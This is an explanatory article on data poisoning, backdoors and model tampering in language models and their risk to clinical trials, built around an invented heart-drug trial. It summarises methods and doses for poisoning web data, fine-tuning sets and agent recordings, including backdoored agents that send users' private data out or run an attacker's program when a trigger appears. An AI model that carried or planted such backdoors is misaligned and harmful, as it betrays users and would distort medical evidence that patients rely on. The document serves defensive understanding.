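# Data poisoning of training sets and open-weight models, and its effect on drug trials and other clinical research

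## What poisoning and open-weight models are, and how a drug trial reaches its result

Data poisoning means deliberately putting material in an AI model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In model tampering, someone changes a finished model, or the files that come with it, and passes it on. Either can produce a model that works well in ordinary use but fails in one circumstance that the attacker chose. This matters to medicine because drug companies have started to use AI models on clinical trial records, and regulators use those trials to decide which medicines companies may sell.

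A hypothetical example shows how a poisoned open-weight model can distort a drug trial. A company is testing whether a new heart drug reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. Someone has to read thousands of discharge notes and decide whether heart failure was the reason for each admission. The firm that handles the data downloads a free language model to do this. Its staff first test the model on 400 notes from an older trial, and its answers match those of two cardiologists on nearly all of them. They do not know that whoever uploaded the model had trained it to record heart failure as some other illness whenever a note mentions a certain side effect. Hardly any of the 400 notes mention the side effect, because the older trial was of a different drug. In the new trial many notes do, and most of those belong to patients on the new drug. The model therefore misses heart failure admissions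 mainly in that group, which makes the drug look better than it is.

The company, the drug and the model are invented. The parts of the story are real enough, though, and each needs some explaining.

### How a model is made

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It consists of weights and code, as Microsoft explained in February 2026 when it released research on detecting hidden behaviours in models. The weights are large tables of numbers, and the code is ordinary software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, which store whatever the model learns. Researchers can find some structure in the weights, but nobody can read through them to find a bad rule the way a programmer can with code.

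Developers begin with pretraining, by far the largest training run. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of general text, much of it from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (mostly weights) would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, which is more text than any staff could read.

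After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. This stage uses much less data, chosen more carefully. The developer first trains the model on written examples of good answers. People then judge which of two answers is better, and the developer uses their judgements to reward the model for the kind of answer people prefer. The examples and judgements may come from many contributors, so an attacker can try to poison this data too.

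Then the developer decides how to release the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. "Open" describes only the weights. The developer may still keep the training data secret, in which case users can't search it for poison. Open-weight models appeal to firms that handle patient records because the records never have to leave the firms' own machines.

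Users often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset of their own, such as a few thousand cardiology notes. A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or editing, and it can have derivatives of its own. A dataset's or model's provenance is the record of where it came from and who has changed it since. In the heart trial, the firm's staff tested the model's accuracy but never asked about its provenance.

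### What an attacker changes, and why

The field's terminology is not settled. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model itself, while Microsoft uses it for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the weights. "Model tampering" is plainer and covers any change to a finished model's weights or accompanying files. An attacker can put malicious code in the accompanying files, so that loading the model runs the code on the user's computer. This is a familiar kind of malware, and ordinary security scanning is the first defence against it. A malware scanner can't detect a behaviour stored in the weights, because it involves no malicious code.

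Attackers also have different aims. The simplest is to make a model worse at everything, and early poisoning research studied this kind of attack. In 2006, researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, others fed spam filters spam full of words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to block legitimate mail too. Such damage is hard to hide because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it usually causes a sharp drop in standard measures of accuracy.

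A subtler attacker trains a single false claim into the model and leaves its other answers unchanged. A medical model might answer thousands of questions well but give the wrong maximum dose for one drug, which barely changes its overall accuracy. But it gives the same wrong dose to everyone who asks about that drug, so a tester who happens to ask will see the error.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or something in an image. Without it, the model behaves normally. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, but studies count it in different ways, so their figures are not always comparable.

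Vassilev and colleagues note that among attacks on predictive models (those that classify or forecast), only backdoors require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, since someone has to insert the trigger. In medicine this is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the trigger is something that already occurs in patient records, like the side effect in the heart trial, the attacker doesn't have to do anything after releasing the model.

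### Prompt injection and honest error

Prompt injection happens while a model is in use. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as one stream of text, and an attacker can hide an instruction in the material. In the heart trial, this would be a sentence in a discharge note instructing the model to record the admission as pneumonia. The attack does not change the model's weights, so the model reads the note correctly once the sentence is deleted. With a backdoor, the problem is in the model and the notes have not been tampered with, so cleaning them does not help.

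Models also make mistakes that nobody planned. A model trained mostly on one country's hospital notes may misread another country's abbreviations. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, which covers only attacks. An attack is deliberate, but a model's output doesn't show whether someone caused an error on purpose. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital whose radiology model misses early lung cancers in patients from certain ethnic groups because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. Nobody discovers the poisoning for three years, because the pattern looks like inequalities in care that researchers have already documented.

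It makes no difference to the patient whether a model missed a cancer because of sabotage or an accidental error, but it matters to whoever tests the model. Testing on a reasonable sample of cases will usually reveal the common accidental errors, but an attacker can choose a trigger because the usual test cases do not contain it.

### From street signs to the open web

Research on backdoors began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. Acting as a dishonest trainer, the researchers took a set of photographs of American road signs, added copies of some with a small sticker on the sign and a false label, and trained a classifier on the combined set. They repeated this for three different stickers. The three classifiers averaged between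 87% and 90% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 90% for an honestly trained one, but they labelled stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time. The researchers also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The customer's test could not have caught the backdoor, since none of the test pictures had stickers on them. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored American classifier and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it from an online collection. The new classifier averaged 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of an equivalent without the backdoor. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the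 other's fell only to 70.2%. These classifiers are small by today's standards, and a result on road signs does not settle what happens in a language model. But the basic pattern has carried over to language models, where a user can get from a stranger a model that behaves well on the test set but badly when the trigger is present.

In *BadNets*, the attacker ran the training and could do anything that would still pass the customer's accuracy test. When a model is trained on the open web, the developer may be honest and competent and the attacker may have no access to the training run, because anyone can publish a page and hope that it ends up in the training text. Research from October 2025, cited by Abtahi and colleagues, found that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the data, and that about 250 were enough. This makes poisoning more feasible for outsiders,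 who can't supply a large share of the data. In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues reported success with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set, and nobody could supply a tenth of 11 trillion tokens.

### How a drug trial reaches its result

A new drug normally needs confirmatory trials, in which a company states beforehand what it expects to find and then tests it. The rules for trials are largely international, because regulators and the drug industry agree on them through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The base text for statistics is still the European Medicines Agency's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the European edition of the ICH E9 guideline. The base text for running trials is the agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The main part of that guideline took effect in the European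 Union in July 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration released it as final guidance two months later (Galio, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, 2026).

The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for starting and managing the trial and arranging its funding. It may pass much of the work to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials, handles data or does statistics for a fee. The firm that downloaded the model in the constructed example is a contract research organisation. The investigators, doctors at the participating hospitals, treat and examine the patients. All work from a protocol, a document that sets out what the trial is for, how it will run and how the sponsor will analyse the results.

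Under the protocol, researchers randomly assign patients to groups called arms. One arm gets the new drug, and another gets a comparator, which may be a placebo, an established drug or the usual care. Randomisation is meant to make the arms alike in everything that affects the outcome, including things nobody has thought to measure. If the arms' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely reason.

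That reasoning holds only if the trial records outcomes in the same way in every arm. A doctor who knows that a patient is on the new drug may, without meaning to, judge a doubtful case more favourably. Blinding guards against this by keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat them and assess the results know. The European Medicines Agency's statistical guideline acknowledges that blinding can fail, since a drug's visible effects may reveal who is taking it. In the heart trial, the side effect also indicates who is taking the drug, but here it reaches a model that someone has trained to respond to it. The result is differential misclassification, in which errors in recording an outcome are more frequent in one arm than in the other. Randomisation cannot correct these errors, because they occur after patients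 have been assigned to the arms.

An endpoint is the outcome by which a trial judges a treatment. A trial should generally have only one primary endpoint, and the protocol has to define it exactly. Even death needs a definition, because a trial can compare how many patients are alive on a fixed date or how long they survive. "Admission for heart failure" needs a much more detailed definition, which a person or a model has to apply to every clinical note.

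The sponsor must also decide in advance how it will analyse the data. Trial data allow many defensible analyses, and a company that had already seen the results could pick the most flattering. So the sponsor writes a statistical analysis plan, which sets out the endpoints, the methods, the comparisons and which patients count. As a rule every randomised patient counts, including those who stopped taking the drug, because leaving people out could undo the balance that chance created. The sponsor has to finalise the plan before anyone breaks the blind, and record both dates. The plan goes to the regulator with the application, and auditors use it to check that the company did what it promised, according to *Statistical Analysis Plan*, a guide from EUPATI, a European organisation that educates patients about drug development. These rules are very effective at stopping a company from choosing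 its analysis to suit the results, but they don't catch wrong entries in the data, and a statistician who follows the plan exactly will carry those errors into the result.

During some trials, especially those where deaths or serious illness are at stake, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results for each arm and can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial early. Apart from this review, the trial stays blinded until the data have been collected. The sponsor then cleans the data, restricts who can edit them, and reveals which patients were in which arm. Its statisticians estimate the difference between the arms, with a confidence interval to show how uncertain the estimate is, and the sponsor writes a report for the regulator.

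The regulator reviews that report and the data behind it, and can inspect the hospitals, the sponsor and the contract research organisation. It does not examine the patients itself, so its decision depends on the records being accurate. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline on good clinical practice, sponsors should therefore keep every transformation of the data traceable. Turning a discharge note into a "yes" or "no" for heart failure is one such transformation.

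## How poisoned material gets into training data

Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker has already inserted the material into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways to do this that require neither luck nor inside access.

### Expired domains and timed edits

The maintainers of a large image dataset usually publish a list of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then, some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and a stranger can buy one and put a different picture at an address the dataset still lists.

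Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for each of ten datasets, less than $60 a year at 2023 prices would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images. To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought several expired domains from each one, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then tried the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They used each of ten pictures to replace 1,000 images whose captions mentioned an unrelated object, and left the captions unchanged. The model they trained on this copy gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label that the researchers had chosen.

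Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method, because editors revert most vandalism within minutes. But developers train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia made twice a month, and false text copied before editors revert it stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict roughly when a given article would be copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit records, without making any edits themselves, that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles, and into a larger share in most of the other languages they studied. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who edited on that scale, but an attacker interested in a single drug might need to edit only a few articles.

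The researchers told the dataset maintainers what they had found, and six of the datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can reject any picture that differs from the original. This stops the expired-domain attack but also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. The maintainers of LAION-400M therefore made the hashes optional, and three datasets released after the paper's publication had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each copy for a day before release to allow time for corrections. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of bad edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes.

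Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and the only one they found was showing advertisements.

A hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, so it cannot detect a page that was false from the start. Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's copy of the public web. It has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to revert changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept material only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This would work better for common subjects than for a new drug or a rare disease, which may have only a handful of pages about it.

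### The scientific literature

A scientific paper looks like text that a training-data filter should keep. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether that appearance was enough to get an invented disease into chatbots' answers. Her team made up "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). One preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a supposed randomised controlled trial with fifty participants.

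The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated that it was made up. Even so, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested more common conditions first and came to bixonimania after ruling those out. A paper in a peer-reviewed journal also cited the work as if the disease were real. The preprint server withdrew the supposed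 trial in April 2026, almost two years after posting it.

The chatbots repeated the hoax, but it is much less clear that anyone's training data was poisoned. Osmanovic Thunström meant the material to reach models through Common Crawl, but chatbots can also search the web while they answer, a possibility she mentions. The timing suggests that at least the earliest answers came from search. Developers usually finish collecting pretraining text months before they release a model, and these answers came within weeks or months of the first posts. The server posted the supposed trial on 6 May 2024, so the April answers must have drawn on the blog posts or the other preprint. The difference affects the remedy, because taking a page down stops a chatbot from finding it but does not remove a claim that a model has already learned.

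Many false papers have nothing to do with AI. Businesses called paper mills sell fabricated papers, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. Retraction Watch's *Iraqi dean earns another retraction for paper posted for sale on Facebook* (2025) describes an article that Taylor & Francis retracted after its corresponding author confirmed that it came from "a concerning source". In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a report of a man with his heart in his abdomen, along with five other papers by some of the same authors. The heart report's author had copied it from an April Fools' joke and later admitted that it was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*.

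None of this is data poisoning as defined here, because the people involved wanted publications and were not trying to influence a model. But if peer review lets through a recycled joke, it is unlikely to stop a careful forger who wants to influence one. Retraction often comes too late as well, because a notice on the journal's website does not delete the article from training sets that already include it. Nobody had cited any of the six papers from *Medicine*, which suggests they had little influence on other researchers, but crawlers collect uncited papers too.

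### Public fine-tuning datasets and recorded agent sessions

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, and developers often download them from strangers. For agents, the data are recordings of sessions that show what an agent saw at each step and what it did next. Developers can produce these recordings cheaply by having a strong model (the teacher) work through tasks on websites or with software tools. They then train a smaller model (the student) on the recordings.

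Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process through the dataset, the base model and the websites or tools that the teacher uses. Each attack planted the same behaviour, in which the agent sent the user's private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output. Their attack success rate is the share of test tasks in which this happened. The tasks came from two standard sets: τ-Bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites.

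The most direct attack is to contribute poisoned examples to the dataset. With about 4,000 clean examples from the shop, adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, but the attack worked 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On WebArena, with about 45,000 clean examples, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned examples and worked 99% of the time at 454. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones. With 200 poisoned examples from the shop, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

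On WebArena, when 5% of the examples were poisoned, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98% of the time, while a string of random characters of similar length worked only 8% of the time. This helps an attacker who wants a trigger like the side effect in the heart trial.

An attacker can also publish a base model that already has the backdoor and let other people fine-tune it. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack's success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. However, they had made these models with very high poisoning rates (50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena), so the result may not hold for a backdoor planted with a hundred examples.

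Environment poisoning, the paper's new attack, requires no access to the dataset or the model. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output and waits for a teacher agent to come across it. This is ordinary prompt injection, and its effect on the teacher ends with the session. But if the teacher obeys, the recording of that session shows an agent reading a certain text and then sending off private data, and a student trained on the recording learns to do the same. After the student trained on such recordings, the hidden instruction's success rate against it rose from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% on WebArena.

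Filters did not catch enough of this material. Boisvert and colleagues ran the data through four guard models, language models that flag harmful content. When the researchers had poisoned the dataset directly, none of the four found more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The one that found the most also flagged 52% of the clean examples from the shop, because these contained addresses and credit card numbers. That model would probably do no better on clinical records, since almost all of them contain personal details.

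One guard model did much better on the recordings from poisoned websites, which contained the hidden instruction, flagging 69% of the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones. Even so, more than 370 poisoned examples would have remained, well above the 225 at which the backdoor first appeared in the earlier WebArena experiment. Filtering is difficult partly because agents routinely send data to other computers. Whether a transfer is harmful depends on what the user asked for, so a filter that checks each action separately can't identify the harmful ones.

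### Hospital staff and annotators

A hospital that trains a model on its own records avoids outside datasets, but many of its employees can add to those records. In the 2026 journal version of their analysis, Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who maintain electronic health records, data analysts and research coordinators. These employees could poison the training data without access to the model or the computers that train it, because entering data is already part of their job. The paper describes possible attacks and reports no actual incidents. Its success rates come from laboratory experiments, many of them on non-medical data. Its estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, mostly between six months and several years, are expert judgement.

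According to Abtahi and colleagues, hospitals' quality checks find mislabelled cases and technical faults, so a forged record in the right format with a plausible diagnosis will pass. Pooling data between hospitals makes a forgery harder to notice. Suppose the million images in the lung cancer example came from 50 hospitals, 20,000 from each. The insider's false images would be 1.25% of one hospital's contribution but only 0.025% of the pool, so that hospital would have a better chance of catching them than the team that trains the model. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own records and sends the others only the resulting changes to the weights. This protects patients' privacy but prevents anyone outside the hospital from inspecting the data.

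Annotators, the people who judge a model's answers during post-training, have a more direct influence. In one scenario, a hospital adapts a decision-support model using between 1,000 and 5,000 clinical examples, and someone with access to the feedback system adds 100 to 200 examples that favour a particular drug for a certain kind of patient. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with them, because doctors often disagree about which drug to prescribe. It would be reasonable to have a second person judge a random sample of the same answers, but this would work only if that person could recognise a pattern across many choices that are each defensible.

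In the most elaborate scenario, which needs no insider, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up consultations enters their stories into the health records, and the hospital later trains its models on those records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. Fraud checks might find nothing because the visits and bills would be genuine, and privacy law makes hospitals wary of searching for patterns across patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and know of no precedent. It also seems a slow and risky way to do what one research coordinator could do alone.

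### Text generated by another model

Developers also train models on text written by other models, and a model trained this way can pick up traits of the model that wrote the text, even if those traits do not appear in it. Alex Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and then had it generate number sequences. They removed any answer that did not fit the required format, which was 23% to 38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a later study of the effect. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining numbers.

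When the researchers questioned this student, it named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. These figures come from the publisher's summary of the study, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed all numbers with negative associations.

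The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student are the same model. An attacker can easily arrange this with an open-weight model by downloading the one that the victim is likely to fine-tune. In experiments on small open-weight models, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also depends on the fine-tuning method (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a table of weights W₀, the new table is W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. The rank r limits how complex the addition can be, and α scales it. The trait passed to the student most strongly at intermediate ranks, and weakly or not at all at very low and very high ones. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

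Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. In one test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same system prompt in training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about its favourite animal. When they removed the prompt for the test, this fell to about 13%, close to the original model's 9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. That fragility may offer medical language models only limited protection, because Abtahi and colleagues report that LoRA is widely used for them, and a company may well keep the same system prompt after fine-tuning.

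Where the conditions hold, filtering the text for the trait does not stop it from spreading, and a reviewer could read the whole dataset without finding anything to remove. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with ordinary prose that the teacher had paraphrased from existing text, and strict filters kept only the faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18 points when the text contradicted it.

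Testing the student afterwards is also complicated, because the student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that when each student became the next one's teacher, a trait that reached the first student usually weakened only slowly over later generations.

Some countermeasures work in the laboratory. Nief and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that removed the effect by ignoring, during training, the tokens on which the teacher's and the student's predictions differ. This requires access to the teacher, which the buyer of a dataset may not have. Another method adds to the training examples the same instruction that gave the teacher its trait. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing preventive methods of this sort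 work only for someone who already knows the trait, which the victim of a deliberate attack would not. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model wrote the text and testing that model directly. A company that buys artificial clinical notes to train on would have to ask the seller which model wrote them and get access to it.

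## How much poison is needed, and whether later training removes it

Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Earlier pretraining experiments, for example, had let the attacker supply 0.1% of the text. Researchers reasoned that clean data dilutes poison, so an attacker needs proportionally more poison to have the same effect on a larger dataset. Developers also train larger models on more text, with a common rule of thumb being about 20 tokens per parameter. For the model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens of poison. If attackers needed that much, the largest models would be fairly safe from outsiders.

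Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) and found it wrong, at least for a simple backdoor. The figure of 250 documents comes from this paper.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

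Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

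The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model trained on the usual amount, but this made no clear difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used for the 600-million-parameter model. An experiment that held the percentage fixed at 0.0035% would have given the largest model over 20 times as much poison as it needed.

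One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. How the poison is spread out also matters. A model trains on batches of examples and adjusts its weights after each batch. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect the attack works only after the model has made a certain number of separate adjustments in response to poison. If the developer shuffles the data, an attacker who publishes poison on the web doesn't have to do anything to spread it across batches.

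The pattern also held for other behaviours. The researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the number of poisoned examples still predicted success much better than the percentage did. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to make the same switch. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

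For the GPT-3.5 experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β quickly approaches zero, and any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to one. The size of the dataset therefore matters very little. According to the formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data as well, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

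Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it during pretraining, but few attackers would want it. Souly and colleagues pretrained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. They left open whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training and whether more complicated behaviours require more poison. A backdoor that makes a model misread one diagnosis in one kind of patient may well need more than 250 documents.

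### A harmful backdoor that survives post-training

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. The target was an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

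The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of the open-weight Qwen3 family. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. Post-training used only clean data. It began with more than 140,000 written examples, continued with pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to command-line tasks.

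The researchers wrote two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the harmful command. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as change logs and forum answers, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. With the most effective trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time when the documents stated the connection as a fact, compared with 3.2% when they imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily replaces a learned way of responding, but seldom contradicts something the model has learned as a fact. This is worrying for medicine, because papers and guidelines consist largely of factual statements, and a filter could not detect a poisoned one by its format.

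They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which would turn up naturally on that company's computers. The file paths worked much better, even when the exact path had never appeared in the poisoned training data. Like the side effect in the heart trial, this trigger needs no further action from the attacker.

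The figure of about 92% is generous because Hu and colleagues gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for breaking into a computer, but the success rate per attempt is much lower. The table gives the results after post-training for models poisoned with plain statements at 0.1%, averaged over three training runs.

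| Parameters | File-path trigger: at least once in 32 | File-path trigger: per attempt | Rare-string trigger: at least once in 32 | Rare-string trigger: per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Comparing the two counts also shows that the backdoor works fairly often on some prompts and hardly ever on others. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of success on each attempt, virtually all of them would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, yet about 7% never did. The rare string is a clearer example. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance on each attempt, 44% of them (1 − 0.982³²) would succeed at least once, but only 10.5% did.

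A model that classifies discharge notes would normally process each note once, so the per-attempt figure is the better guide for a clinical trial. A model that misclassified half of the affected notes could still do a lot of damage.

Hu and colleagues also report some success with poison making up only 0.0005% of the data, in a single training run of the largest model with the rare-string trigger. The harmful command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of the prompts, and in 0.07% of all attempts. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was real but very weak. In a run with 20 times as much poison, the command appeared for slightly fewer prompts (0.8%), which the researchers attribute to chance differences between runs.

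### Percentages, counts and larger models

These results may not conflict with the 250-document finding, because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. They tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes, and the attack failed every time. The 0.0005% dose was 2,500 documents totalling 500,000 tokens, or about 200 tokens each, so 250 of these documents contained only about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment.

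The 0.0005% dose is the fairer comparison, since its 500,000 tokens are close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Their backdoor worked reliably after pretraining, while the other barely worked after post-training. The other backdoor's behaviour was harder to teach and also had to survive more training, and the experiments don't show which of these explains the difference.

Each behaviour may still need a roughly constant number of documents, with harder behaviours needing more. The 0.1% dose was about 500,000 documents. If the count matters, a similar number might be enough for a much larger training set. If the percentage matters, poisoning 11 trillion tokens at 0.1% would take about 55 million documents of the same length. An attacker could use a language model to write half a million short texts, as the researchers did, but getting them all into a training set would be harder.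 The same question applies to any dose given as a percentage, including the 0.001% in a well-known experiment with medical misinformation.

Hu and colleagues did too few runs to show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. They put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger into datasets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, using a larger model for each larger dataset. The attack succeeded at least once on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. If the number of documents mattered, these results should be similar, and if the percentage mattered, they should decline steadily. They fit neither pattern. Each result comes from one run, and even at the 0.1% dose, repeated runs with identical settings differed widely. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4%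 to 83.5%.

There is better evidence that larger models are more susceptible to the same amount of poison. In the main experiments, all three models were trained on the same number of clean tokens and poisoned documents and differed only in size. The success rate rose with size for both triggers. Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of clean data together, and the effect of the poison stayed about the same. Both results make sense if a larger model learns more from each poisoned document while the additional clean text weakens the effect somewhat. The same amount of poison also worked better on larger models in Boisvert and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

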